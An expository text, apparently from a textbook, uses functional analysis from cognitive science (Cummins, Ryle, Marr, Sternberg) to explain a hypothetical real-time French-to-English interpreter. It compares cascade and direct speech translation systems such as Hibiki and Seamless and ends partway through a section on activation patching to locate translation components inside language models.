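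In a conventional computer, engineers can continue the analysis down to the physical circuits. To add 80 and 17, the machine represents them in binary as 1010000 and 0010001 and adds column by column. Ignoring carries from the right, the sum digit in a column is 1 if exactly one of the two digits is 1, and the machine carries 1 if both are. Both numbers have a 1 in the sixteens column, so the machine writes 0 there and carries 1, which gives 1100001, or 97. A circuit can detect that both digits are 1 with two switches in a row, since current gets through only if both are closed. The current's behaviour can be explained by subsumption under the laws of physics, so the analysis can stop there. The textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* calls these lowest-level operations *primitives*.

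An analysis can be useful long before anyone identifies the primitives. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that people see colours with three kinds of nerve fibre, each most sensitive to a different colour. He admitted in 1868 that anatomy offered no basis for the theory, but it explained how colours mix and why some people are colour-blind. In the twentieth century, researchers found three kinds of receptor in the eye, with pigments that respond most strongly to different wavelengths.

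### Ryle's regress of instructions

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle described another regress, which concerns instructions rather than inner viewers. He was arguing against the idea that acting intelligently always means consulting instructions and then carrying them out. Following instructions is itself something that people do well or badly. *Acting Automatically* (Hertzberg, 2023) gives the example of instructions that require a screwdriver. The reader has to know what a screwdriver is and how to use one. If every skill needed instructions, applying them would need further instructions, without end. So people must be able to exercise some skills without following instructions. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle compares people who can use a concept but can't state its rules to people who know their way around their own parish but can't read a map of it.

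Functional analysis doesn't require every subcapacity to consist in following instructions. A program is a list of instructions, but the circuit that carries out an addition instruction does so without following further instructions. Similarly, Cummins explains how someone who knows nothing about baking can bake a cake from a recipe if no step requires special skill.

Julia Tanney, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, thinks this kind of answer misses part of Ryle's point. Thinking is something we do carefully or carelessly, so she doubts that a theory is still about thinking if it replaces that activity with a mechanism that simply runs. Her doubt is about what counts as thought, and a functional analysis can still explain how a program arrives at "ninety-seven".

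### A capacity's parts and a system's parts

The subcapacities in an analysis may all belong to the whole system. Someone who multiplies 27 by 32 on paper works out 2 × 7 and 2 × 2 and carries a 1 to get 54, then works out 3 × 7 and 3 × 2 and carries a 2 to get 81, which stands for 810. Adding 54 and 810 gives 864. The person performs every step, and the analysis doesn't imply that their brain has one part for multiplying single digits and another for carrying.

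Atkinson (1998), in *Wholes and Their Parts in Cognitive Psychology*, uses the example of 27 × 32, from a later book by Cummins, to distinguish two projects. Analysing a capacity means finding the simpler things a system does to do something complicated. Analysing a system means finding its parts, what they do and what they're made of. Atkinson warns against assuming a "box for every capacity". People can recognise espresso machines, coffee cups and cakes, but nobody has a separate visual system for each. One part can also do several jobs, as the tongue does in eating, tasting and talking, and several scattered parts can share one job.

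This matters for the interpreter because testing its behaviour can at best show which subcapacities it has. If it handles every number that contains "vingt", it must in some sense be able to recall that the word means 20. But it may have no subsystem that does only this, and the components involved may also help to translate months and prices.

Psychologists often propose parts of a capacity based on what each part does, without knowing where it is in the brain. Atkinson's example is speech shadowing, in which a person repeats someone else's speech almost as soon as they hear it. One model contains three routes from hearing to speaking. In one, the brain picks out the individual speech sounds, matches them to familiar words, converts each word's heard form into its spoken form, and splits that into sounds to pronounce. People can also repeat invented words such as "blick", which this route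 couldn't handle, so at least one other route is needed.

### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a system that processes information. The *computational* level describes what the system computes and why computing it is useful, the *algorithmic* level describes the steps, and the *implementation* level describes the physical parts that carry them out. *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms* (Egan, 2017) illustrates these levels with Marr's theory of how the visual system finds edges.

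At the computational level, the system applies a function called the Laplacian of a Gaussian, which blurs the image and measures how sharply the brightness changes. For a single row of six points, leaving out the blurring, one can calculate

change at point i = I(i − 1) − 2I(i) + I(i + 1)

where I is the brightness. If the row reads 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50, the results for the four middle points are 0, 40, −40 and 0. The switch from positive to negative marks the edge. At the algorithmic level, a system could blur the image first and then calculate the changes, or do both with one combined filter, and get the same result. At the implementation level, nerve cells or a computer chip could do the work.

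The computational level also includes facts about the surroundings. Egan notes that this calculation helps an animal to see only because, in our world, sharp changes in brightness tend to mark real boundaries, such as the edges of objects. Likewise, the rule for French numbers works for a speaker from Paris but not for one from Geneva, who would usually say "nonante" for 90.

A specification of the interpreter's tasks is roughly a computational-level description, and a functional analysis of how it completes them is mostly an algorithmic-level one. A correct description at one level does not determine what happens at the levels below.

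### Choosing between rival analyses

The interpreter could look up each number in a table of 100 French names and their English translations instead of combining values. If neither method makes mistakes, both give the same answers for every number from 0 to 99. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* calls two such systems "weakly equivalent". Systems are "strongly equivalent" if they also use the same procedure, built from the same primitives. Psychologists use three kinds of evidence to find out whether an analysis describes the procedure a system actually uses.

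In the nineteenth century, Franciscus Donders measured how long people took to press a key when they felt a mild shock. They took longer when the shock could come to either foot and each foot had its own key. Donders treated the extra time as the time needed to decide. This method works only if adding a decision leaves the other stages unchanged, which later researchers doubted.

In the 1960s, Saul Sternberg used a design that avoided adding a stage. Participants memorised a short list and then had to say whether a test item was on it. They might compare the item with the entire list before answering, or stop as soon as they found a match. If each comparison takes c milliseconds, everything else takes a milliseconds, and the list has n items, the predicted times are:

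| | Item on the list | Item not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the whole list | a + cn | a + cn |
| Stops at a match | a + c(n + 1)/2 on average | a + cn |

With six items and 40 milliseconds per comparison, stopping at a match would save 100 milliseconds on average when the item was on the list. Sternberg found that response times rose equally steeply with the length of the list whether or not the item was on it, which suggests that people checked the whole list even after finding a match. This is surprising, because most people would guess that they stop at a match.

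Timing is less informative about language models. A model does about the same amount of computation per token however hard the question is, so a difficult sum needn't take it longer than an easy one. It may write more tokens before answering a hard question, but that depends partly on how its developers trained it.

**Errors.** In experiments with briefly shown letters, people mistook E for F, or E for L, more often than the reverse. This fits an analysis on which people recognise letters by collecting their strokes. Someone who misses the bottom stroke of an E is left with an F, but to mistake an F for an E they would have to add a stroke that isn't there. Errors in arithmetic can also reveal the steps a person used. Someone who multiplies 27 by 32 in the usual way but forgets every carry gets 654, and it's hard to think of another method that would give that answer.

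The interpreter's errors could also distinguish the two analyses of how it handles numbers. If it looks numbers up in a table, a missing entry should affect only one number. If it combines values and sometimes adds when it should multiply, it will turn 80 into 24 and 97 into 41, and make the same mistake on every number from 80 to 99.

**Intermediate states.** Allen Newell and Herbert Simon asked people to think aloud while they solved puzzles. In one puzzle, each letter stands for a digit, D is 5, and

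DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT

In the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where each letter stands for a digit and D is 5, the last column gives 5 + 5 = 10, so T is 0 and 1 carries over. The next column is then L + L + 1, so R must be odd. Newell and Simon recorded one person's progress on the puzzle as a graph of 238 states of knowledge, including dead ends. They inferred 14 rules from the graph and built a program from them that reproduced about 80% of it. Two programs that reach the same solution by different routes would both pass a test of their answers, but they would not both match the person's steps this closely. Newell and Simon took the rules from the same record they used to check the program, so a similar match on a new puzzle would have been stronger evidence.

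Researchers also need to know whether a capacity is primitive. One test is whether it changes with what people believe about the task. When Stephen Kosslyn asked people to picture a map and move their attention from one place to another, they took longer if the places were further apart. This might mean that mental images have a built-in spatial layout, which takes time to cross. But when Liam Bannon changed the instructions so that people only had to give the compass direction of the second place, distance no longer affected how long they took. If the delay came from a primitive capacity, the instructions shouldn't have mattered.

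### Does an explanation have to describe real parts?

An analysis could pass all of these tests without anyone knowing which parts of the system carry out the simpler capacities. *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* (Piccinini and Craver, 2011) argues that such an analysis is a "sketch" of a mechanism that leaves out some of the structure, and that adding the missing structure turns it into a full explanation. On this view, a psychologist who analyses memory and a neuroscientist who studies nerve cells are describing the same mechanism in different amounts of detail.

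The main reason for this view is that many different procedures could produce the same behaviour, so an analysis that ignores the parts might describe only how a system could work. Weiskopf, in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, replies that evidence can rule out wrong analyses without identifying parts. If someone explains how a child does long division by the abilities to multiply and copy numbers, a researcher can test those abilities separately.

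Weiskopf argues that some good explanations contain components that match no part of the system. One example is a model of how people recognise objects from different angles, which breaks each object down into simple solid shapes such as blocks and cones. Like people, the model does worse when a picture is rotated in its own plane, but not when it is mirrored. To bind a shape's features together, the model uses links that carry signals infinitely fast, which the modellers knew no brain could contain. Weiskopf defends the links by arguing that they represent a real phenomenon, the synchronised firing of distant groups of nerve cells, without describing how it happens.

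This example seems to support both sides. The analysis into simple shapes helps explain why rotation makes recognition harder, whatever the brain uses to synchronise its cells. But the infinitely fast links look exactly like a gap in a sketch, because the model doesn't explain how the cells synchronise.

Egan defends explanations that are even more abstract. People can hold their eyes still in complete darkness for 20 seconds or more, so the brain must keep track of where the eyes are pointing. One model explains this with a network that adds up signals about the eyes' movements. If the eyes move 10 degrees right and then 4 degrees left, the total is 6 degrees right. Mathematically, the network integrates velocity to get position. Egan thinks identifying this function helps explain how the eyes stay still, even if no quantity in the calculation corresponds to an identifiable component. Craver's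 colleague David Kaplan had proposed a stricter rule, that a model explains only to the extent that its variables correspond to parts and activities of the mechanism. Kaplan told Egan that only some of the variables have to correspond, so they disagree less than it first appears.

Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, argues that whether an explanation needs details about the brain depends on the question it answers. Sternberg's result answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?" His participants were no quicker when the item was on the list than when it was absent because they checked the whole list rather than stopping at a match. Knowing which nerve cells did the checking would add nothing to that answer. But a complete explanation of why one person pressed a key at a particular moment would have to include the person's brain.

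Rumana also points out that a functional analysis depends on a task that has right and wrong responses. Piccinini and Craver may be right that functional analysis is mechanistic explanation with details missing if tasks are just whatever mechanisms do. But if a task exists independently of the mechanism that performs it, functional analysis includes something that a description of the mechanism leaves out. Live interpreting seems to be independent in this way, since the makers of an interpreting system can decide what counts as a correct translation before writing any of the program.

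For practical purposes, whether an explanation has to identify parts depends on what someone wants to do with it. An analysis of the interpreter's subcapacities may be enough to predict which numbers it will get wrong. But an engineer who wants to repair the fault without retraining the whole program has to know which parts cause it.

### Layers and lists of skills

Functional analysis is only one way to divide a competence. In the 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed building robots in layers that each produce a complete behaviour. The bottom layer steers the robot away from obstacles, the next makes it wander, and another makes it explore by heading for distant places. Each layer connects the robot's sensors to its motors, and higher layers can override lower ones. If the exploring layer breaks, the robot still wanders and avoids obstacles.

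In a more conventional design, one component interprets what the sensors detect, another makes a plan and a third carries it out. None of these can move the robot sensibly alone. Similarly, in the analysis of French numbers, a subcapacity such as recalling that "vingt" means 20 doesn't translate anything without the other steps. Brooks's layers are easier to build and test one at a time, because each does something useful as soon as it works. But explaining a layer's behaviour still requires analysing it into simpler capacities. The bottom layer's capacity to avoid a chair, for example, involves measuring the distance to the chair and turning away.

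A taxonomy of skills sorts competences without explaining how a system produces them. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, divide the capabilities of language models into 14 domains and 91 subskills. They arrange the domains in three layers, from "primitive" ones such as attention and memory, through reasoning and language, to "integrative" ones such as planning and moral reasoning. Unlike Brooks's layers, these classify capabilities and don't run anything. Fang and colleagues state that the taxonomy doesn't model what happens inside a language model, and that they haven't independently tested the relations between its layers.

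Such a list helps show what researchers neglect. When Fang and colleagues sorted 15,934 papers about language models, they found that 22.3% directly studied how models handle meaning in language and 21.3% studied reasoning, while six of the 14 domains each appeared in fewer than 2%. A taxonomy can also suggest what to test when a system fails, as can the statistical models that estimate separate skills from test scores.

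A taxonomy can be mistaken for a functional analysis. Fang and colleagues base their layers partly on which abilities children develop first and which seem to support others in people. But they also observe that language models can do well at difficult reasoning and still be unreliable at counting. If a model can reason well about some problem without counting reliably, reliable counting isn't one of the subcapacities it uses to solve that problem, even if a person would need it.

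### When parts interact strongly

Functional analysis is most useful if researchers can study the parts of a system one at a time and then work out what they do together. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon called a system "nearly decomposable" if each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends only on their combined effect in the long run. In *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, Schierwagen (2018) argues that cognitive science assumes that brains have this property and that they may not.

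Schierwagen expresses the assumption as

P(S) = P₁(S₁) ∧ P₂(S₂) ∧ … ∧ Pₘ(Sₘ)

Here P(S) means that the system S has the capacity, each Pⱼ(Sⱼ) means that a part Sⱼ has a simpler capacity, and ∧ means "and". So the system has the capacity exactly when every part has its own. This requires each part to keep its capacity whatever the other parts do. If the parts interact strongly, each one's contribution may depend on the others.

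Removing parts one at a time can fail to show how much each contributes. If two parts produce the values 3 and 4 and the system adds them, the output is 7. Setting the first part to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting the second to zero lowers it by 4, so the two losses add up to the whole output. If the system multiplies the values instead, the output is 12, and setting either part to zero lowers it by 12. The losses then add up to 24, twice the output, and there is no good way to divide the 12 between the parts.

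The ecologist Richard Levins thought that the problem was worst in systems whose parts had evolved together, because it may not be clear what the parts are. Schierwagen concludes that cognitive scientists should stop assuming they can understand complex cognitive systems by taking them apart. This conclusion is too strong as an objection to Cummins, who defines a part's function by what it can do within the system, so the part needn't be able to do the same thing alone. The system's organisation can also involve operations other than addition. For example, if a system multiplies its parts' outputs of 3 and 4, anyone who knows that it multiplies can predict its output from theirs.

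The objection is stronger against the common method of removing a part, seeing what the system can no longer do, and concluding that the part did it. This method can mislead in neural networks because training adjusts all the parameters together, so a component may come to depend on many others. A researcher can test how nearly decomposable a network is by removing two components separately and then together, and checking whether the drop in performance from removing both equals the sum of the separate drops.

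## Building real-time speech translation from parts or as one network

Engineers build real-time speech translation in two main ways. A *cascade* is a chain of separate components that recognise the speech, translate the text and speak the result. A *direct model* is a single network trained to turn speech in one language into speech in another. Both can interpret French into English, so a functional analysis of that capacity into simpler ones doesn't settle which parts a system has.

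An interpreter has to recognise what the speaker is saying, remember it, decide when they have heard enough to translate the next piece, translate it, and say it in English. These activities overlap because the speaker keeps talking while the interpreter speaks. Someone translating a letter hardly needs to remember the text or decide when to translate, since the whole text is in front of them.

*Streaming Translation and Transcription Through Speech-to-Text Causal Alignment* (Koshkin, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both with a sentence that begins "I met the man who was wearing a red hat" and later mentions his blue suitcase. Japanese puts the main verb at the end, so an interpreter working into Japanese has to remember "met" for several seconds while the speaker describes the man. French and English word order differ less, but "une voiture rouge" is "a red car", so an interpreter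 who has heard only "une voiture" doesn't yet know the second English word.

### The wait-k rule

The simplest way to decide when to translate is to stay a fixed number of words behind. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *STACL*, proposed this *wait-k* rule for text. The system waits for k words, outputs one word of translation, and then outputs another each time a new word arrives. When the sentence ends, it outputs the rest without waiting. The number of source words it has received when it chooses output word t is

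g(t) = min(k + t − 1, |x|)

where |x| is the number of words in the source sentence. With k = 1, the system has to choose the second English word after "une voiture" and can only guess the colour. With k = 2, it has already received "rouge".

Ma and colleagues also introduced *average lagging*, which measures how many source words a system is behind:

AL = (1/τ) × Σ [ g(t) − (t − 1)/r ], summed from t = 1 to t = τ

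Here r is the number of output words per source word, and τ is the position of the first output word that the system chooses after receiving the whole source sentence. The term (t − 1)/r is how far the translation has got, in source words.

"Elle a vu trois grands chiens dans le jardin" and "She has seen three big dogs in the garden" have nine words each, so r = 1. With k = 3, the system chooses "She" after "Elle a vu", "has" after "trois", and so on up to the seventh word, "in", which it chooses after "jardin". So τ = 7. As t goes from 1 to 7, g(t) goes from 3 to 9 and t − 1 goes from 0 to 6. The difference is always 3, so the average lagging is 3 words. For sentences of equal length, the average lagging is always k.

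If the English were 12 words long, r would be 4/3, and the lag would grow from 3 words to 4.5 by the seventh output word, averaging 3.75. To prevent this drift, Ma and colleagues let the system output an extra word now and then.

A short wait makes the translation worse. BLEU, the usual measure, scores a translation from 0 to 100 by the words and phrases it shares with human translations. In Chinese-to-English translation, a model trained and tested with k = 3 scored 36.7, one with k = 9 scored 41.0, and one that waited for the whole sentence scored 43.2. When the researchers made the whole-sentence model follow the rule with k = 3, it scored only 30.2. Translating an unfinished sentence therefore seems to take some skill that translating a complete one doesn't.

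Part of that skill is anticipation. One Chinese sentence reads, word for word, "Bush president in Moscow with Putin meet". A model trained with k = 2 outputs "met" after the first four words, because many sentences in its training data that began similarly were about meetings. The guess would have been wrong if the sentence had ended with "quarrel".

The rule's main weakness is that some sentences need a longer wait than others. German, for example, often puts the verb at the end of a subordinate clause. Koshkin and colleagues point out that a small k then forces a system to make up the verb, while a large k causes an unacceptable delay.

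### Learning when to speak

Hibiki, a direct model from the French laboratory Kyutai, learns from its training examples how long to wait. In *High-Fidelity Simultaneous Speech-To-Speech Translation*, Labiausse, Mazaré and colleagues (2025) prepared those examples by working out which French word each English word depends on. They gave a text translation model more and more of the French sentence and looked for the French word whose addition most increased the log-probability of the correct English word.

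Suppose the probability of "red" as the second English word is 1% after "une", 2% after "une voiture" and 90% after "une voiture rouge". The natural logarithm of this probability rises by 0.7 when "voiture" arrives and by 3.8 when "rouge" arrives. The second rise is larger, so "red" should come after "rouge". The researchers then delayed the English speech so that each word came after the French word it depended on.

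To find out how much this helped, they trained other versions of Hibiki with simpler delays. They scored quality by automatically transcribing the English speech and calculating BLEU, and they measured delay in seconds with a version of average lagging.

| Delay in the training examples | Quality (BLEU) | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 2.5 s |
| Constant 2 seconds | 10.0 | 2.5 s |
| Constant 10 seconds | 22.5 | 9.0 s |
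| Until the end of each sentence | 25.6 | 21.5 s |
| Set word by word from context | 25.9 | 5.6 s |

The interpreter was slower and translated worse with the constant ten-second delay than with delays set from context. Waiting helps most where the next word is uncertain, so a system that can detect those points needs less delay overall.

### What passes along a cascade

Misiunas and Ablavatski (2025), in *Real-time speech-to-speech translation*, describe the three stages of earlier systems. Speech recognition turns sound into text, machine translation turns that text into another language, and speech synthesis turns the translation into sound. If a caller says "Le médecin a rappelé le patient", the recogniser outputs the sentence as text, and the translator outputs "The doctor called the patient back".

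Each component stores different information. The recogniser needs to store how French words sound and which words tend to occur together. The translator needs the meanings of French words and the sentence structure of both languages, and the synthesiser needs English pronunciation and at least one voice. A Korean-to-English system could use the same synthesiser.

The scaffold, the software around the models, often holds the speech and decides when to translate, so these capacities don't need components of their own. For example, *Language-free Experience at Expo 2025 Osaka* (2026) describes a Japanese system that automatically cuts the recognised text into chunks and translates them one after another. The system decides that enough has arrived to translate when it ends a chunk.

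### How errors and delays add up

Suppose the makers of the invented interpreter first build it as a cascade. The recogniser succeeds on 95% of excerpts, the translator on 92% and the synthesiser on 98%. If any failure spoils the excerpt and the failures are independent, the whole chain succeeds on

0.95 × 0.92 × 0.98 ≈ 0.857

or about 86% of excerpts. Every component meets the makers' 90% standard, but the interpreter doesn't. Making the synthesiser perfect would raise the total only to 87.4%. To reach 90%, the makers could improve the translator from 92% to 96.7%.

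The components' failures aren't independent when the same excerpts are hard for several of them. For example, a caller who slurs words may also use slang that the translator handles badly. This overlap raises the overall success rate, because two failures then spoil only one excerpt. The chain would succeed on 92% of excerpts, the same as its weakest component, if the failures overlapped as much as possible, and on 85% if no two failures fell on the same excerpt.

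Those limits assume each component does as well in the chain as it did alone. The translator's 92% might come from a test on carefully typed French, while the recogniser leaves out commas. If the translator succeeds on only 85% of what the recogniser gives it, the total drops to 79%. A translator can also repair some errors. If the recogniser writes "ces" ("these") for "ses" ("his" or "her"), which usually sounds the same, the rest of the sentence may make the right word obvious. The makers therefore have to test the whole chain as well as its parts.

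Delays add up too. Suppose the recogniser needs 0.5 seconds after a piece of speech ends, the translator 0.6 and the synthesiser 0.4. If each waits for a complete four-second sentence, the English starts 5.5 seconds after the French. Soniox, a company that sells such systems, explains in its glossary entry *Speech-to-speech translation* that components can also work in parallel. The translator starts on the first clause while the recogniser is still working on the second.

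If the first clause lasts 1.2 seconds, the English now starts after 2.7 seconds. The three components together still delay each clause by 1.5 seconds, but the delay doesn't grow unless a component is slower than the speaker. The drawback is that the translator has to process each clause before the speaker finishes the sentence.

Misiunas and Ablavatski, who work at Google, say earlier cascades had a delay of four to five seconds, which forced people to take turns. They give this figure while introducing Google's direct model, so it may not represent the fastest cascades.

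### What a direct model can carry

Hibiki translates French speech into English speech without producing a French transcript. An audio compression component splits the incoming sound into 12.5 frames per second and encodes each frame as up to 16 tokens. For each new frame, the network takes in the French tokens and generates tokens for a frame of English, which may be silent. The compression component then converts the English tokens into sound.

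A direct model receives the sound itself, so it can preserve information that text leaves out. In French, "Tu viens" can be a statement ("You're coming") or a question ("Are you coming?"), depending on the speaker's intonation. A good recogniser would add a question mark to the question, but ordinary spelling has no mark for sarcasm, as when someone says "Bravo" after a waiter drops a tray. A direct model could in principle give the English "Bravo" the same tone.

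Whether a direct model conveys a speaker's tone depends on its training data. Kyutai's researchers used a cascade to make the data for Hibiki, a direct model. They transcribed French recordings, translated the text, and generated English speech in a voice copied from ten seconds of the original. The copied voice preserves how the speaker sounds, but the sarcasm of a particular "Bravo" would probably be lost before training started. Google also used speech recognition, text translation and speech synthesis to prepare data for its direct model.

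Tone remains a weakness of speech translation in general. In *The Interspeech 2026 Challenge on Transfer of Pragmatic Intent in Speech-to-Speech Translation*, Ward, de Korte and colleagues (2026) compared how well systems conveyed what speakers meant to do with their words, beyond the literal content. The best system scored 1.2 points below human performance on a five-point scale.

### Text inside direct models

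Many direct models also produce text, which makes them more like cascades. Hibiki generates English text as it goes, and the sound in each frame depends on that text. A version trained without the text scored 17.1 for quality, compared with 25.9 for the full model, and its average delay was 14.3 seconds rather than 5.6. Google's model outputs a text token with each group of audio tokens. The text token guides the sound and lets engineers score the translation without transcribing speech.

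SeamlessM4T, from Meta, is even closer to a cascade. *Joint speech and text machine translation for up to 100 languages* (SEAMLESS Communication Team, 2025) presents it as a single model that translates speech in 101 languages into speech in 36. According to Meta, one component uses the translated text to generate units of speech, and another turns those units into sound. Together they do roughly what a synthesiser does in a cascade. Nature Asia reported that SeamlessM4T translates speech up to 23% more accurately than existing systems.

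Hibiki still differs from a cascade in that the part that produces speech receives the main network's internal activations as well as text. These activations can carry information about the speaker's voice.

Engineers can also combine or separate the other capacities. *A Pocket Offline Model for Simultaneous Speech Translation as CUNI Submission* (2026) describes a system from Charles University in Prague in which one network turns speech directly into translated text and a separate rule determines when to write. Koshkin and colleagues' model Hikari, which turns English speech into German, Japanese or Russian text, has no such rule. Its vocabulary includes a "wait" token that becomes more probable when the next word is uncertain, so the model's choice of token determines both what it writes and when.

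### Current systems

*Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation Without Aligned Data* (Labiausse, Fabre and colleagues, February 2026) introduced Hibiki-Zero, one of the strongest direct models whose construction is public. It has three billion parameters, and its main network started as a text-only language model. The developers trained it to translate French, Spanish, Portuguese and German into English, on about 40,000 hours of speech per source language. It can use the last four minutes of a conversation as context.

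Its developers didn't work out a delay for every word, as they had for the original Hibiki. They roughly matched up whole sentences and then improved the timing with reinforcement learning. At regular points in a recording, the model received the reward

reward = 0.6 × BLEU(output so far) + 0.4 × BLEU(complete output)

The first term compares the output so far with a reference translation of every sentence the speaker has started. A model that waits too long scores badly on this term because it has produced little output by then. Mistakes from translating too early lower the score on both terms.

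The researchers compared three systems on French. The short recordings are 2 to 20 seconds of speech from the European Parliament, and the long ones average about 45 seconds. "Seamless" is a version of Meta's system that translates while the speaker is talking.

| System | Short: quality (BLEU) | Short: average delay | Long: quality (BLEU) | Long: average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seamless | 32.8 | 2.8 s | 23.9 | 6.2 s |
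| Hibiki | 31.8 | 3.5 s | 26.4 | 6.8 s |
| Hibiki-Zero | 34.6 | 2.8 s | 28.7 | 6.1 s |

Human raters also gave Hibiki-Zero 67 out of 100 for the naturalness of its French-to-English translations, compared with 57 for Hibiki and 21 for Seamless. But the long recordings are synthetic speech, which is probably easier to recognise than a phone call.

The results also show why the makers of the invented interpreter have to say how they will measure their three-second limit. In the long recordings, Hibiki-Zero was 6.1 seconds behind on average, which is over the limit, but it finished only 2.3 seconds after the speaker did, which is within it.

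Google's direct model has a fixed two-second delay, plus computation time. It translates Spanish, German, French, Italian and Portuguese to and from English. Google uses it in video calls and on its Pixel 10 phones. A newer system, Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, detects more than 70 languages and preserves a speaker's intonation, pacing and pitch, according to Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) reports, among other faults, that the voice can change after a long pause and that the model can have trouble identifying the language of people with non-native accents.

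Cascades remain strong in the yearly competition of the International Conference on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT). In the track for real-time translation, systems turn speech into written text. In 2025, a group at the Polytechnic University of Valencia entered a cascade that it had built by adapting existing models to continuous speech (Iranzo-Sánchez, Iranzo-Sánchez and colleagues, 2025, *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2025 Simultaneous Speech Translation Translation task*). The cascade's successor combines the recogniser Parakeet with the language model Qwen 3.5 and covers every language pair in the 2026 competition.

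*MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) gives several reasons for keeping the cascade design: cascades did best in the 2025 competition, they had strong results on the newer Hearing2Translate benchmark, and engineers can choose each component freely. Koshkin and colleagues report that cascades dominated again in 2026, when only one entry was end-to-end. But they also report that their own small direct model had the lowest delay of the systems they compared from English into German and Russian, with competitive quality. So the popularity of cascades doesn't prove that direct models are worse at the task.

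The broadest comparison for spoken output is Koudounas, Futami and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models*. They tested cascades and direct models on ten languages paired with English, using 46 measures. One cascade used Whisper to recognize speech, Gemma 3 to translate and CosyVoice3 to generate speech. The best and worst designs were within a few points on translation quality, but more than 30% apart on naturalness and on preserving the speaker's voice. No design was best at everything. The systems received complete recordings before translating, so the comparison doesn't show which design would do best in real time.

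### Testing and repairing each design

A cascade and a direct model can perform the same five activities with different parts:

| Subcapacity | In a typical cascade | In Hibiki |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise speech | Recogniser | Main network |
| Hold what has arrived | Stored text in the scaffold | Main network |
| Decide when to translate | A rule, such as wait-k | Main network |
| Translate | Translator | Main network |
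| Speak | Synthesiser | A smaller network and the audio compression component |

The table lists what each part contributes to, but this doesn't imply that Hibiki's main network goes through four separate steps. The network may start on the English without first identifying the French words as such.

The text that passes between a cascade's components makes it easier to find which one caused a failure. Suppose a cascade fails on 18 of 40 phone calls. The developers correct the French transcripts by hand, rerun the rest of the cascade, and find that 13 of the 18 calls now succeed, so recognition errors caused those 13 failures. They can train the recogniser on telephone speech, or buy a better one, without changing the translator.

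With Hibiki, a tester can inspect only the English text. If it contains "poison" where the speaker said "poisson" ("fish"), the network probably confused two French words that sound alike, but there is no French transcript to confirm this. The English text does help separate translation errors from speech errors, which is why Koudounas and colleagues score both the text and a transcript of the spoken output. On the long French recordings, Hibiki-Zero scored 30.6 for its text and 28.7 for its speech, while Seamless scored 27.8 and 23.9, so Seamless lost more between text and speech. Some of each loss may come from errors in transcribing the speech. When Kyutai's researchers evaluated the original Hibiki, they replaced the recogniser used in earlier studies because it made frequent mistakes.

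A direct model is easier to improve as a whole. Hibiki-Zero's developers could improve its translation and timing with one reward, whereas the makers of a cascade would have to adjust the translator and the waiting rule to suit each other. Hibiki-Zero's developers also added Italian by training the model on 850 hours of speech, which raised its score on short Italian recordings from 14.3 to 31.9, about the same as Seamless. A cascade needs a recogniser and a translator for each new language, though these may already exist. Google's Pixel phones use a cascade alongside the direct model to cover more languages.

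Repairing one fault in a direct model can affect everything else it does. For example, Hibiki learned to speak as soon as it had enough context for the next few words, which broke up its English with pauses. *NaturalFlow* (2026) reduces these pauses by training the model further on examples of more and less fluent output, but this training has to avoid making the translation worse or slower. After Hibiki-Zero learned Italian, it kept most but not all of its ability in the original four languages. In a cascade, by contrast, replacing the synthesiser would not change how well the system recognises French.

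## Finding the parts of translation inside a language model

A language model that translates has no translation component that an engineer can remove and test alone, as they can with the translator in a cascade. Training adjusts all of the model's parameters together, and the model uses the same layers to write poems and add numbers. To find out whether it has separate subsystems for the simpler capacities in a functional analysis, researchers have to change the numbers inside the model while it runs and see how the output changes.

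### From two prompts to a list of heads

*Activation patching* starts with two prompts that differ in one respect. Suppose we want to know which components make a model write in French. The *clean* prompt contains English sentences with French translations, followed by a new English sentence. The *corrupted* prompt is the same except that the translations are in other languages, so the model has no reason to choose French. We run the model on both prompts and record what each attention head outputs. Then we run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one head's output with its value from the clean run. If the correct French token becomes more probable, the head carries information about the difference between the prompts. Its score is

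Δ = log p(correct token, with the head patched) − log p(correct token, without patching)

If patching a head raises the probability of "Le" from 10% to 40%, the head scores ln 4, or about 1.39. A head that raises it from 10% to 10.5% scores 0.05. Repeating this for every head gives a ranking.

A high score shows that restoring the head brings back some of the behaviour, but not that the model needs the head. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the reverse experiment, which tests for necessity by putting a corrupted value into a clean run. Researchers can also test for necessity by *ablation*, which means switching off the top heads. They need to compare the result with switching off randomly chosen heads, because any damage to a network might make it worse. *Steering* tests whether the heads are sufficient. Researchers add the heads' usual output to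 a model whose prompt doesn't ask for the behaviour, and see whether the behaviour appears.

### Writing in the right language and keeping the meaning

Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, proposed that translating a sentence involves two subtasks: identifying which language to write in, and producing a sentence with the same meaning. Their clean prompts gave a model five sentences with translations and then a sixth sentence. There were no instructions, so the model had to work out the task from the examples. Each kind of corrupted prompt removed the information needed for one subtask. For English to French, the prompts were:

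| Prompt | Answers in the five examples | What the examples still show |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | French translations | Write in French and keep the meaning |
| Language corrupted | Correct translations into other languages | Keep the meaning |
| Meaning corrupted | Unrelated French sentences | Write in French |

A sentence has many tokens, and a head may matter at only some of them. The researchers therefore fed the model the correct translation token by token, and patched at the point where the clean and corrupted prompts led to the most different predictions. They measured the difference as

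D = Σ p(w) log( p(w) / q(w) )

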